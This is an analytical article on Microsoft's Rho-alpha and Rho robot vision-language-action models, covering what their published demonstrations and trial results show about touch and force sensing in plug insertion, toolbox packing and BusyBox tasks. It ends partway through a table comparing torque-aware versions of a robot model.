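The recordings would be harder to obtain. Scale AI, a data company, collected the demonstrations for the UR AI Trainer, and a touch version would need similar demonstrations from robots with sensors on their grippers. Microsoft might also have to change how it cleans the data. It removed the segments of its own robot recordings in which operators made mistakes, but a touch-equipped model has to learn from events such as a plug catching on a socket. If the cleaning removes both the snag and the recovery, the model loses an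 example of how to respond.

### How Rho relates to Rho-alpha

Bagaria and colleagues do not mention Rho-alpha, so they do not explain how Rho relates to it. Rho-alpha would have been an obvious example in their discussion of touch, since it is Microsoft's own touch-equipped model.

The two projects overlap. Kolobov, who explained Rho-alpha to the press, led the Rho project. Both models come from the Phi series, control two arms and have a separate action expert. Bagaria and colleagues thank Teradyne Robotics, which owns the maker of the UR5e, as a participant in the Research Early Access Program. Microsoft Research had offered Rho-alpha through that program.

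Rho-alpha may have been an early version of Rho, given its name and Hellebrekers's work on both early Rho architectures and ways of adding touch. But the two models probably differ in more than touch input. Rho's backbone derives from Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, whose technical report dates from March 2026, two months after the Rho-alpha announcement. Microsoft could have used an unpublished version earlier, but Rho's test results should not count as results for Rho-alpha without confirmation that the two share a design.

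Microsoft continued to present Rho-alpha as a model with touch, and in February 2026 it repeated the January wording on touch and force on its Azure website. By July, it had rewritten the page and dropped the mention of force. The new text called Rho-alpha an "early-access research model" and included a link to try it on Microsoft Foundry, but did not state the terms or whether users could download the weights.

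According to the July text, Rho-alpha learns from corrections without "an explicit retraining cycle". Rho's published method involves retraining, but only of the small network that supplies the starting noise. The researchers trained and tested that network in separate stages.

| | Rho-alpha | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or released | 21 January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Touch input | Yes | No |
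| Force input | In development in January and February 2026 | No |
| Technical description | Promised in January | Full report |
| Access | Early-access programme; Foundry link on the July 2026 page | Weights on Hugging Face, code on GitHub |

The September report could be the technical description Microsoft promised in January, but Bagaria and colleagues do not present it as one. A lab that wants to experiment with touch can download Rho and its training code, but it would have to supply its own sensors and touch recordings and modify the network.

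## The plug insertion demonstration

Microsoft's January announcement includes a video of Rho-alpha inserting a power plug, a task in which touch should matter. Two UR5e arms with tactile sensors respond to a prompt to pick up the plug and "insert it into the bottom socket of the square surge protector". The video plays in real time.

Microsoft Research states in the clip's caption that the robot's right arm "has difficulty inserting the plug into the outlet" and that a person guides it in real time. The Robot Report also noted this on launch day. The caption omits how long the person helped and whether the person or the model controlled the final push. The announcement mentions a 3D mouse as a typical tool for such help but does not identify the device used in the clip.

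### What one assisted clip can show

The clip is good evidence that Rho-alpha could control arms with tactile sensors at a practical speed and bring a plug as far as the socket. It is also fairly candid for a launch video, since Microsoft could have left out the episode or the caption.

The January demonstration is not evidence that the model could insert the plug. When Microsoft tested its Rho models in September, it counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished without human help and the plug was still in place at the end. The January attempt would have counted as a failure under that standard.

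Even an unassisted success would have shown little about reliability. A company needs only one success to make a video, and a robot that succeeds 5% of the time will average one in every 20 attempts.

The clip reveals even less about touch. The tactile sensors may have helped even though the arm had difficulty, since the same model without them might have dropped the plug before it reached the socket. Or the sensors may have registered the snag clearly, but the model may have had too few examples of recovery to learn how to respond. Microsoft did not publish a plot of the sensor readings alongside the video, which would at least have shown whether the hand changed course when the pressure jumped.

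### The phases of an insertion

Whether touch could have helped the right arm depends on the phase in which it got stuck. An insertion has roughly six phases, which rely on vision and touch to different degrees.

| Phase | What the robot does | What cameras can show | What fingertip touch can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Carries the plug to the socket | Where the plug, socket and obstacles are | Whether the plug is slipping or tilting in the grip |
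| First contact | Brings the prongs against the socket | Little, because the plug and fingers cover the slots | A jump in pressure at the moment of contact |
| Search | Slides the prongs over the surface to find the slots | The rough direction of the slots | Drag along the surface, and a sudden change when the prongs drop in |
| Alignment | Turns the plug until the prongs fit | A large tilt | Uneven pressure, which indicates the side that is catching |
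| Push | Drives the prongs in against friction | Whether the plug is still moving | Rising resistance, or the plug sliding back through the fingers |
| Seating | Stops when the plug is fully in | Whether a gap remains, if a camera can see it | A sharp rise in resistance |

The approach relies almost entirely on vision, so some engineers treat it as a separate problem. Shah's *Multimodal RLPD for Industrial Robotic Cable Insertion* describes a Stanford project in which a UR5e plugs in network connectors. The system works in stages so that learning can focus on the insertion. Shah lists the difficulties near the socket as a blocked view, snagging cables and the need for accuracy to within a fraction of a millimetre and about a degree.

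The robot has to detect at first contact that the prongs have landed on plastic, where pushing harder will not help. *Rocky's Open-Source Build Thread (AI for Industry Challenge)* describes a robotics competition program that inserted the plug straight down without checking the force, so a misaligned plug kept pressing on the port. Rocky planned to make the program lift the plug whenever the force exceeded 20 N, but this did not work yet at the time of the post.

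That remedy needs only a single force value, which a wrist sensor can supply. Fingertip sensors are more useful for deciding what to do after the robot stops pushing, because the plug's tilt between the fingers can suggest which side has caught.

### How finely a camera can see the socket

The amount of searching a robot has to do depends on how accurately it can see the slots. If a camera above the table supplies a 256-pixel-wide image that spans 500 mm, each pixel covers about 2 mm. A camera on the wrist is closer to the work. If its image spans 100 mm, each pixel covers

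100 mm ÷ 256 ≈ 0.4 mm.

Both widths are assumptions because Microsoft has not published its cameras' fields of view. The flat prongs of an American plug are about 1.5 mm thick, so they would be less than one pixel thick in the table view and nearly four pixels thick in the wrist view.

Suppose the prongs enter the slots if they are within 0.5 mm of the right place in each direction. If the robot's estimate is off by up to one pixel of the table view, the slots could be anywhere in a square about 4 mm wide. Each attempt covers a square 1 mm wide, so the robot might need up to 16 attempts. If the estimate is off by up to one pixel of the wrist view, the first attempt should succeed.

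A neural network can locate an edge to within less than a pixel from the way the edge shades neighbouring pixels. But the wrist camera's view also gets worse just when the robot needs it, because the plug covers the slots. On a two-armed robot, the other arm's wrist camera may help if that arm is holding the power strip, since the camera is then close to the socket and views it from a different angle.

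Tilt is another source of error. If the prongs extend 40 mm beyond the fingertips and the plug rotates 3 degrees in the grip, the prong tips move 40 × tan 3° ≈ 2.1 mm. That is about one pixel in the table view and five in the wrist view. A gel sensor in the fingertip could measure the rotation directly, even when no camera can see the prongs.

### Plug insertion without touch in September

In September, Microsoft published success rates for plug insertion by a different model, Rho, which takes no touch input. It ran on a different robot, an FR3 Duo with one camera facing the table and one on each wrist. One arm had to steady a power strip while the other pulled out an adapter, turned it and plugged it into a second strip, all within 30 seconds.

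Bagaria and colleagues used this task to test midtraining, the stage in which Rho is trained on many tasks on one kind of robot. They finetuned three versions of the model on the same set of about 150 plug demonstrations and ran 30 trials of each version.

| Passes through the FR3 Duo midtraining data | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| One | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Two | 26 of 30 (87%) |

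If midtraining made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 18 and 26 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The gap between 23 and 26 could easily be due to chance. In a separate comparison on this task, the midtrained Rho beat the better of two other VLAs by 20 percentage points.

Much of the improvement came when the plug started in an unusual position or near the edge of the workspace. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that midtraining taught the model how far the arms reach and how they move. If they are right, midtraining mainly fixed mistakes made before the prongs reached the socket, when touch would have helped little.

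The arms may also have compensated mechanically for some of the missing touch. The FR3 Duo's impedance control lets them give way like springs. If the prongs arrive 1 mm off-centre and the edge of the slot slopes inward, the socket can push them into line. That takes 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 N at a sideways stiffness of 200 N/m, but 1 N at 1,000 N/m, where the prongs would be more likely to jam. Microsoft did not publish the stiffness it used.

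### Turning a correction into training data

The person in the January clip helped the robot get one plug into one socket. Microsoft also wants the model to learn from such help so that it needs less in future.

In January, Microsoft Research described this ability as a goal it was "working toward". On its Azure website, Microsoft uses nearly the same wording but writes that "our work enables" such improvement. Microsoft edited the January page five days after the launch, so it may have toned down a stronger original claim, but the surviving versions don't show whether it did.

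*FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Rho uses to learn from corrections. Andrey Kolobov and Tess Hellebrekers co-wrote the paper and also worked on Rho.

The second half of the name comes from DAgger, an older technique that addresses a weakness of learning from demonstrations. Skilled operators rarely get a plug stuck, so their recordings contain few examples of freeing one. A robot trained on those recordings will still get plugs stuck and then has little to imitate. DAgger lets the robot make its own mistakes and collects the right response to each.

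FlowDAgger applies this idea to models that turn random noise into movement, as Rho does. In Rho's version, it works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task while a person watches. When it goes wrong, the person takes over with a SpaceMouse.
2. Software records the movements the robot actually made, along with what the model observed beforehand.
3. The software works backwards through the model's ten steps from noise to movement, to find starting noise that would have produced those movements.
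4. It runs the steps forwards again from that noise. If the result differs too much from the recorded movements, it discards the example.
5. A small network learns to predict the recovered noise from the model's internal summary of the images and instruction and from the robot's position.
6. On later attempts, this network supplies the starting noise in place of a random draw. The rest of Rho stays as it was.

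The third step is harder than it looks. When Rho generates a movement, each step has the form

x_new = x_old − 0.1 × v(x_old)

where v is the action expert's prediction. To reverse the step, the software has to solve

x_old = x_new + 0.1 × v(x_old)

in which the unknown x_old is on both sides. It therefore starts with a guess, puts the guess into the right-hand side and repeats with the result. Take a toy case in which v(x) is simply x and x_new is 0.4. Starting from a guess of 0.4, the formula gives 0.44, then 0.444, then 0.4444, and the exact answer is 0.4444… The method converges as long as v does not change too sharply with x.

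Murray and colleagues tested this repetition on a simulated assembly task with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The original model succeeded 64% of the time. Training on noise from a single backward pass lowered this to 59%, while repeating each reverse step five times raised it to 87%.

*UniSteer* (2026), which appeared two months before *FlowDAgger*, also converts human corrections into noise for a frozen model. The approach is attractive because ordinary finetuning on a few corrections can damage the model's other skills. Kolobov told TechTalks in January that a model learning from feedback on one task may get worse at others "unless care is taken to combat this", and suggested pooling the data and updating the model periodically.

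Murray and colleagues measured this damage in simulation by adapting π0.5 to a hammering task. The model's average success on five other tasks fell from 96% to 88% after adaptation with FlowDAgger, and to 2% after ordinary finetuning. Even with FlowDAgger, success on one of the five tasks, pushing an object, fell from 96% to 56%.

FlowDAgger is also limited to movements the frozen model can already produce, so a model that has never wiggled a plug to free it may not be able to learn this from corrections alone.

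### Results on difficult starting positions

Murray and colleagues also tested FlowDAgger on eight tasks with physical robots, including plug insertion. Twenty corrected episodes raised the plug insertion success rate from 60% to 72%, compared with 66% for ordinary finetuning. Of the eight tasks, plug insertion used the most corrections and had the second-smallest gain.

The September test with Rho went better. Bagaria and colleagues chose ten difficult starting arrangements, with objects at the edge of the workspace or at unusual angles. They ran three trials from each, collected 15 corrected episodes and then repeated the 30 trials. Successes rose from 20 to 28.

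As in the test-tube experiment, the corrections were collected in the same arrangements used for the test, so the result is only weak evidence that Rho would do better with a socket in a new place. The 30 trials are also less informative than trials in 30 separate arrangements would be, because three trials from the same position are likely to have similar results.

The progress scores help show where the robot failed. A trial earned half a point for picking up the plug and half for inserting it correctly. Before the corrections, the average score was 83.3%, or 25 points over 30 trials. The 20 successes account for 20 points, leaving five for the ten failures, or half a point each. So the robot almost certainly picked up the plug in all ten and failed at some point between pickup and insertion. The same calculation for the second round gives half a point for each of the two remaining failures.

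All the failures came late in the task, but that does not necessarily make touch more relevant. The robot also has to carry and turn the plug after picking it up, and those movements are hardest at the edge of the workspace. The scores do not distinguish a plug that arrived at a bad angle from one that caught on the rim.

The design of the small network suggests that the corrections mostly addressed carrying and turning the plug. The network receives only an average over all the image and text features, which probably blurs a misalignment of a millimetre but still indicates roughly where the socket is. The action expert still receives the full detail of the camera images and can make the fine adjustments if the plug arrives at a reasonable angle.

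### What the success rates imply about touch

Rho succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, so it does not need touch to insert a plug under these conditions. The person correcting it could not feel the plug either, because an ordinary SpaceMouse only sends movements to the robot. The operator still rescued most of the attempts using sight and judgement.

Touch may still be needed. Suppose the prongs catch 1 mm to the left of the slots in one trial and 1 mm to the right in another, and the plug hides the difference from the cameras. The person, who can lean over for a better look, moves the plug right in the first case and left in the second. The two cases look the same to the small network, so it learns the average of two opposite corrections. A touch reading that differed between the cases could solve this problem, but more corrections would not.

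Human corrections and contact sensing also work well together. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), Xu, Hou and colleagues combined corrections with force feedback and force control, and reported a 64% improvement in success rates across four tasks, including gear insertion. Their system measures force rather than fingertip touch, and the overall gain does not show how much the force signal and the corrections each contributed.

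The September scores also don't measure how hard the robot pressed. A robot that forces the prongs in and scrapes the socket scores the same as one that slides them in gently, as long as the plug stays in place. If touch mainly made insertion gentler, the success rate might not change.

Comparing January with September also cannot show how much touch helps, because the robots, the models and probably the plugs were different, and January provides only one assisted episode. A useful test would compare two versions of one model, trained on the same demonstrations with and without the touch readings, on the same robot and from the same starting positions. To reliably detect an improvement in success rate from 60% to 80%, a lab would need about 80 trials of each version. The task would also need to be harder than September's, because a model that already succeeds 28 times out of 30 has little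 room to improve. A socket that the cameras cannot see, such as one behind a desk, would be a better test.

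## The toolbox and BusyBox demonstrations

Microsoft's January announcement has two more clips of UR5e arms with tactile sensors, both involving a toolbox and both shown in real time. The prompts are "Place the tray into the toolbox and close the toolbox" and "Take the tray out of the toolbox and put it on the table". In the caption, Microsoft Research mentions human help only for the plug, so Rho-alpha probably handled the toolbox on its own. If so, these are the only two clips of unassisted work on a robot that definitely had touch sensors.

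Six other clips show Rho-alpha operating BusyBox, a box of buttons, switches, sliders, wires and a knob. Microsoft does not mention tactile sensors or name the robot in its caption for these clips.

### Contact in packing a toolbox

The first problem is gripping the tray firmly enough. Suppose a loaded tray weighs 12 N (about 1.2 kg), two arms share the weight equally, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Each gripper has two fingers, so it must squeeze with at least 6 N to hold its 6 N share (2 × 0.5 × 6 = 6). If the tools slide to one end and one arm carries 9 N, a 6 N grip is too weak and the tray starts to slip. A camera can show the tools sliding, but a fingertip sensor that measures sideways force can show how close the grip is to failing.

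Keeping the tray level depends less on touch. If the hands are 400 mm apart and one is 10 mm higher, the tray tilts by about 1.4 degrees, which the robot can calculate from its joint positions. It needs touch or a good camera view only if the tray has rotated or slipped in a gripper.

Two arms holding one rigid object can also pull against each other. Suppose each arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and the model sets the hand targets 4 mm farther apart than the tray allows. Each spring then stretches by 2 mm, so each arm pulls on the tray with 1,000 N/m × 0.002 m = 2 N. This pull isn't visible in the camera images because the tray doesn't move. Stiffer arms would pull harder, perhaps hard enough for the tray to slip out of the fingers.

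As the tray goes into the box, the box gradually takes over its weight. The load on both grippers falls at about the same height if the tray goes in squarely, but if a corner catches on the rim, the load on that side falls first. Touch could therefore reveal a caught corner even when it sits only 5 mm too high, which from above looks almost the same as being in place.

A badly seated tray also stops the lid from closing. The robot can detect this without fingertip sensors if it can measure force at the wrist or infer it from the joints. It can use the position of its hand to track how far the lid has closed, and resistance that starts well above the closed position suggests an obstruction.

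Taking the tray out is probably easier than putting it in. The robot still has to grip the tray and free it from the sides, but setting it down on a table takes much less precision. Rho also did better at taking test tubes out of a rack than at putting them in.

### Toolbox packing without touch in September

Bagaria and colleagues tested Rho on a very similar task, also with two UR5e arms. They finetuned it on about 150 demonstrations and ran 30 trials. The robot had to lift a tray full of tools and materials, fit it into the toolbox without tilting or spilling it, close the lid and engage the latch, a step the January prompt did not ask for. Each trial could last up to 60 seconds, but the robot always finished sooner.

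π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, were finetuned on the same demonstrations and tested in the same trials. All three models also did a second task, in which the robot picked up two small electronic parts and placed them in the empty compartments of a tray.

| Model | Toolbox packing | 95% interval | Small electronics | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 30–64% | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 42–75% |
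| π0.5 | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 10–37% | 12 of 30 (40.0%) | 25–58% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 7–34% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 5–30% |

The intervals are calculated here from the published rates, using Wilson's method. For an observed success rate p in n trials, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For Rho's toolbox result, this gives (0.531 ± 0.190) ÷ 1.128, or 30% to 64%. Rho might therefore pack the toolbox in fewer than a third of attempts or in almost two thirds.

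Rho is probably better than π0.5 at this task. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as 14 successes to 6 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the size of the advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 47 percentage points. The trials don't show whether π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 is better. On the electronics task, the gap between Rho and π0.5 could easily be luck.

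Some of Rho's advantage may come from its midtraining on this robot, which included other recordings of packing tools and electronics. The two models it was compared with started from their general versions.

At a 47% success rate, recording one successful attempt takes about two tries on average, so the January toolbox clip doesn't show whether Rho-alpha is more reliable than Rho. Microsoft has published no toolbox success rate for Rho-alpha, with or without its touch sensors.

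The electronics task shows more clearly where touch might help this robot. Each completed stage earned a quarter of a point, and Rho's average score was 82.5%, or 24.75 points over 30 trials. Its 18 successes earned 18 of those points, so the 12 failures averaged 0.56 points each. Many of those failures must therefore have come after the robot had placed the first part, while it was trying to pick up the second. Bagaria and colleagues also report that Rho failed more often in picking up the parts, while π0.5 tended to fail in the final placement.

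The parts are about 38 mm long and 13 mm wide, and the area the robot can grip is about the size of its fingertips. The width of the gripper opening already shows whether the fingers have closed on something. A fingertip sensor could also show where the part sits between the fingers and whether it is about to slide out, which might prevent some failed picks.

### The BusyBox tasks

BusyBox is a physical test for robots that Microsoft researchers designed for other labs to build. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D-printed box of six modules that snap together in a three-by-two grid. Five modules have controls, and the sixth has a display and the main electronics. Optional sensors record the position of every control ten times a second. Andrey Kolobov and Tess Hellebrekers co-wrote the paper with others.

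The January clips cover six kinds of task. The right-hand column of the table below is an estimate of what touch could contribute. The other columns follow the prompts and the rules that Fortier and colleagues gave the people who recorded demonstrations.

| Task in the clip | How people demonstrated it | Second arm | Possible use of touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the green button | Press with a closed gripper | Not needed | Confirming contact |
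| Pull out the red wire | Pull out the end nearer the robot | Not needed | Detecting that the wire is slipping through the fingers |
| Flip the top switch on | Push the switch with one gripper | Holds the box by a handle | Judging whether the switch or the box is giving way |
| Turn the knob to position 5 | Nudge with a closed gripper | Gives a camera view, and holds the box if it moves | Noticing lost contact when the gripper hides the knob |
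| Rotate the box clockwise | Not specified | Needed in the September version | Keeping both grips secure |
| Move the top slider to position 2 | Push with a closed gripper | Not needed | Little, because the cameras can usually see the position |

The robot needs a second arm to hold the box still while the first flips a switch. The box has to be light, because each arm of the robot used for the recordings can lift only 750 grams, and a light box slides easily. Suppose the box weighs 10 N and its coefficient of friction with the table is 0.4. It then starts to slide at a sideways push of 4 N. If a switch needs 6 N to flip, a single arm pushes the box across the table instead of flipping the switch. When the second arm holds the box by its handle, the first can apply the full 6 N to the switch.

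The robot has to push hard enough to flip the switch, but it doesn't necessarily have to measure the force. A model without touch can learn to aim past the switch and keep pushing until it flips. A camera can show both the switch changing position and the box starting to slide.

The location of the sensors matters too. People demonstrated the button, slider and knob tasks with the gripper closed, so the two fingers pressed against each other and touched the control with their tips or outer sides. If Rho-alpha learned the same technique and had sensors only on the inner surfaces of its fingers, those sensors would mostly have measured one finger pressing on the other. Fingertip sensors, if the robot had any, would probably have been most useful in the wire-pulling clip, because the wire lies between the fingers.

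Microsoft did not show Rho-alpha inserting a wire, a BusyBox task that resembles plugging in a power plug. Fortier and colleagues left wire insertion out of their main test because neither of their models could consistently reach a 10% success rate.

### Tests on rearranged boxes

The BusyBox paper is about affordance generalization, its term for the ability to use familiar controls on an unfamiliar object. A person who has used one BusyBox can use another with its modules in different places, and Fortier and colleagues tested whether VLAs could do the same.

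The researchers collected 1,993 demonstrations on one standard arrangement of the box, using Mobile Aloha, a two-armed robot that a person steers. These included several hundred recoveries, in which the robot began in a position where earlier models had tended to get stuck. The recoveries were particularly helpful for pulling wires and turning the knob. They then finetuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model, on all the demonstrations.

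Each model received the same 60 instructions on three boxes, with ten instructions for each kind of task in the January clips. The first box had the standard arrangement. The second had its buttons, wires and display in new places, with the buttons upside down. The third had its buttons, knob, sliders and switches in new places, with the wires module flipped.

Each trial lasted 30 seconds. To succeed, the robot had to end with the requested control in the right position and every other control where it started. If it set the slider correctly but knocked the knob from 2 to 1, it failed. GR00T N1.6 sometimes lost points by continuing to adjust the controls after it had finished the task.

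Both models did fairly well on the standard box and much worse on the second. Failures were more common even on switches that had stayed in place, possibly because the modules around them looked different. The third box was harder still, and GR00T N1.6 failed every wire task on it, often by pulling out a wire of the wrong colour.

Most failures on the rearranged boxes began before the robot touched the right control. π0.5 often froze. GR00T N1.6 usually moved its arms to where the module would have been on the standard box, although the main camera had all the modules in view. Fortier and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised arm positions and relied too little on that camera.

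Fortier, Adamson and colleagues found an even sharper drop in an earlier version of the paper, written for a 2025 workshop. They finetuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 1,042 demonstrations and tested it with 60 instructions per box. It succeeded in 18 trials on the standard box and in none on the two rearranged boxes, where it reached for the wrong module.

In ten trials of each task on the standard box, π0 turned the knob in five, pushed a button in four, pulled a wire in four, moved a slider in three, flipped a switch in two and never inserted a wire. Contact may have been most difficult in the last two tasks, since flipping a switch takes a lot of force and inserting a wire takes very exact alignment. The evidence is weak with so few trials, and flipping a switch also requires two arms to work together.

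Touch would not have fixed the main problem on the rearranged boxes, because a fingertip sensor can't locate the buttons before the robot reaches them. At most, it could help the robot detect that it had pressed bare plastic. GR00T N1.6's behaviour also suggests a risk in adding touch. A model that can memorise arm positions instead of looking at the box might also memorise the usual sequence of touch readings instead of responding to them.

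Others have tried to improve BusyBox results by making better use of vision. *LoLA* (2025) describes a model trained on part of the BusyBox recordings and tested on six of the tasks with a two-armed Aloha robot. The paper attributes the model's gains to a closer link between the camera images and the positions of the robot's hands.

### BusyBox without touch in September

By September, models without touch could do most of the tasks in the January clips. Bagaria and colleagues finetuned Rho on about 2,000 BusyBox demonstrations for the YAM Box robot and ran 60 trials, ten for each of the six kinds of task. Within each kind, every trial used a different instruction and starting position. Rho succeeded in 54 trials (90%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 95%).

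π0.5 had the same success rate. GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, another open-weights VLA, did worse, even though MolmoAct2's training had included 720 hours of data from a similar robot. Bagaria and colleagues treat this as a test with plentiful data. The tasks are also short, and an experienced operator can usually finish one in less than 15 seconds.

The improvement from π0's 18 successes in 60 trials to Rho's 54 therefore did not require touch. The two tests used different robots and amounts of data, and the later test replaced wire insertion with moving the box. Excluding wire insertion, π0 succeeded in 18 of 50 trials, still far below Rho's 90%.

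The YAM Box also had no obvious mechanical substitute for touch. Its software turns Rho's targets into joint positions, and Bagaria and colleagues do not mention impedance control, which the other two robots use. But BusyBox's designers built it to survive rough handling, so a robot can press a switch much harder than necessary without losing points.

The January BusyBox clips are very weak evidence about touch, even if the robot in them had tactile sensors. They show Rho-alpha doing one example of each kind of task, and a model with only cameras and proprioception later succeeded at such tasks nine times out of ten.

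### Designing a test of touch

As with plug insertion, a lab would need to run the same model with the touch signal on and off. The sensors should stay on the fingers in both cases, because a soft sensor surface can improve the grip even when the model gets no data from it. The lab should also alternate between the two versions, as Bagaria and colleagues did when they compared models.

One way to turn off the touch signal is to train a model with touch and then feed it uninformative readings during the test. Zeros are a poor choice if they normally mean that the fingers are touching nothing, since the robot might reopen its gripper or squeeze harder. Readings recorded during another trial look more realistic. If performance doesn't change, the model was probably ignoring touch.

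If performance falls, the model was using the touch signal, but a model trained without it might have learned to do as well with cameras. Only the other method, training a second version without the touch readings, shows whether touch adds anything the other inputs can't supply.

Contact conditions also have to vary in ways the cameras can't see. Otherwise, the model can learn one motion that works every time. In the toolbox task, the lab could hide weights inside identical-looking tool cases so that the tray is sometimes heavier at one end. It could also use several toolboxes that look alike but differ in how tightly they fit the tray. The demonstrations need the same variety, or the model can't learn what the different touch readings mean.

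BusyBox would be easy to adapt because its design files are public and its modules can be separated. A lab could build several switch modules that look the same but take different amounts of force to flip, or put the box on surfaces with different friction. The built-in electronics could record when the switch flips, and a force sensor under the box could measure how hard the robot pushes, which would show whether tactile sensing makes the robot gentler.

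The standard tasks are too easy to show much improvement in success rates. If touch halved Rho's failures on BusyBox, from six in 60 to three, a difference that small would often arise by chance. Reliably detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% would take about 430 trials of each version.

The toolbox task leaves more room for improvement, but the final success rate is not a sensitive measure of it. If Rho's four stages were equally difficult and independent, each would have to succeed about 83% of the time to give the overall rate of 47%, since 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47. If touch then raised the success rate for seating the tray from 83% to 95% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise only to about 54%, and a lab would need around 800 trials per version to detect the difference. If the lab scored the seating stage separately, it would need only about 100 trials per version that reached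 that stage.

Wire insertion may be the best BusyBox task for such a test. Fortier and colleagues found it too hard for comparing models that rely on cameras, which leaves plenty of room for touch to improve performance. The wire also sits between the fingers, where a tactile sensor can measure it.

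## Microsoft's plan to add force sensing

Microsoft has said very little about force sensing. In January, Microsoft Research said work on it was "underway" and that it would add further senses to Rho-alpha using "the same blueprint" as for touch, meaning co-training.

As of early December 2026, Microsoft appears not to have published any force-sensing results, a release date or a description of a sensor. Its rewritten product page doesn't mention force sensing, but that is only weak evidence that the company dropped the work, because the whole text changed.

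The blueprint would need recordings that include force. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026) point out in *ForceVLA2* that only some of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot recordings, include force. Microsoft could fairly easily record its own force data with the sensors built into its UR5e arms.

Simulation could supply more force data. A simulator can calculate the load at the wrist by adding up the contact forces, which should be easier than simulating how a tactile sensor's gel deforms. But the size of the simulated forces depends on the stiffness assigned to the objects, so a model could learn the right direction of a force but the wrong strength.

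### What a wrist sensor measures

A wrist force sensor sits between the arm and the gripper and contains a structure that bends slightly under load. *Learning Physical Interaction* explains that strain gauges turn the bending into electrical signals, which a calibration converts into three forces and three torques. Engineers call these six numbers a wrench.

The sensor's reading includes contact at the far end of whatever the robot is holding. Suppose the robot lowers a plug and the right prong lands on the rim of its slot with a force of 4 N. The sensor measures a 4 N push back along the arm and, if the prong is 6 mm to the right of the sensor's axis, a torque of 4 × 0.006 = 0.024 N·m. If the left prong catches instead, the torque has the opposite sign, so the robot can detect which side is stuck.

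Software has to separate this torque from other effects. For example, if the prongs are 200 mm from the sensor, a sideways drag of 0.5 N on them produces a torque of 0.1 N·m, about four times as large. However, Xiang and colleagues note that even a very imprecise reading of the direction of the force and torque can guide a peg into a hole.

The wrist sensor cannot measure grip force. When two fingers squeeze a plug with 10 N each, the forces point in opposite directions and cancel, so the reading would be the same at 20 N each. The sensor also cannot show where on the fingertip the plug is pressing. If both prongs touch the rim with 2 N each, the reading is the same as for a single 4 N push in the middle.

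Touch and force readings together can show what has gone wrong when neither is enough alone. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers squeezing with 10 N each can hold the plug against a push of 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10 N. If inserting the plug takes 15 N, it slides back through the fingers and the force measured at the wrist levels off at about 10 N. That could look like a jam, and the robot might push harder. A fingertip sensor would show that the plug is sliding and that the robot should tighten its grip.

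### Measuring, responding and commanding

A robot can measure force without responding to it. The reading might only trigger an emergency stop, or a model might receive it but move the same way regardless. A model responds to force if its movements change with the reading, for example if it lifts the plug after a jam. A model that commands force also outputs a target, such as "push with 8 N", for a low-level controller to carry out.

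Microsoft's January statement is about perception, so it covers measuring force and, if training works, responding to it. In it, Microsoft does not promise that Rho-alpha will command a force.

Under impedance control, the depth of the position target below a surface limits how hard the hand can press, but the actual force depends on where the surface is. If a power strip sits lower than expected, the plug presses too lightly or never touches it.

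Admittance control works the other way round: it measures the force and computes how far the hand should give way. In one direction, the rule is

M × a + B × v + K × d = F

where F is the measured outside force, d is how far the hand has moved off its planned path, and v and a are the speed and acceleration of that movement. The engineer chooses the virtual mass M, damping B and stiffness K. With K = 500 N/m, a steady 5 N snag eventually moves the hand by 10 mm. The arm itself needs only ordinary position control, so this method suits the UR5e.

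To hold a target force, an engineer can drop the mass and spring terms and subtract the target:

v = (F − F_target) ÷ B

If the sensor reads 5 N, the target is 3 N and B is 100 N·s/m, the hand backs away at 20 mm/s. Against a hard surface where each 0.1 mm of travel changes the force by 1 N, it has to retreat 0.2 mm to reach the target. A controller that updates every 2 milliseconds moves the hand 0.04 mm per update, so it settles gently. One that updates ten times a second moves it 2 mm between updates, which is ten times too far, and the hand loses contact. A VLA that predicts a chunk about once a second is therefore too slow to correct the force itself, but it can supply the target for a faster controller.

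Hybrid position-force control holds a position in some directions and a force in others. *Learning Physical Interaction* writes it as

u = F(S₂ × e_F) + P(S₁ × e), with S₁ = I − S₂

Here u is the command to the robot, e_F is the force error, e is the position error, and F and P are the force and position controllers. S₂ is a grid of zeros and ones that selects the directions for force control, and S₁ selects the rest for position control. When the robot pushes a plug straight down, S₂ selects only the vertical direction. If the target force is 8 N and the sensor reads 5 N, the robot pushes harder downwards while it holds its sideways position.

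This works well when the directions are obvious, as in wiping a flat board, but they may not be when inserting a plug. If the slots are 1 mm to the left, a robot that holds its sideways position will press on bare plastic with 8 N. The model still has to move the sideways target or let the hand drift towards the slots.

Li and colleagues argue that position targets control only six of the twelve quantities that describe a hand's pose and the forces on it, and that adding force targets extends control towards all twelve. The gain appears smaller from the equation above. Each direction gets either a position target or a force target, so the robot still controls six quantities at a time, but with a choice of which six.

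### A charger test with and without torque

The most useful comparison for Microsoft's plan comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TA-VLA*. They used a two-armed robot without a force sensor and estimated the torque at each joint from the electrical current in its motor:

torque = k × current

where k is a constant of the motor. A push on the hand shows up in the joints because the arm acts as a lever. For instance, 5 N at a distance of 0.4 m from a joint's axis adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 N·m.

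Zhang and colleagues finetuned four versions of π0. The first had no torque data. The second received recent torques as an input. The third did not receive torques but learned to predict future ones along with its movements, and the fourth did both. They ran 20 trials per task with each version.

| Successes out of 20 | No torque | Torque as input | Torque prediction only | Both |
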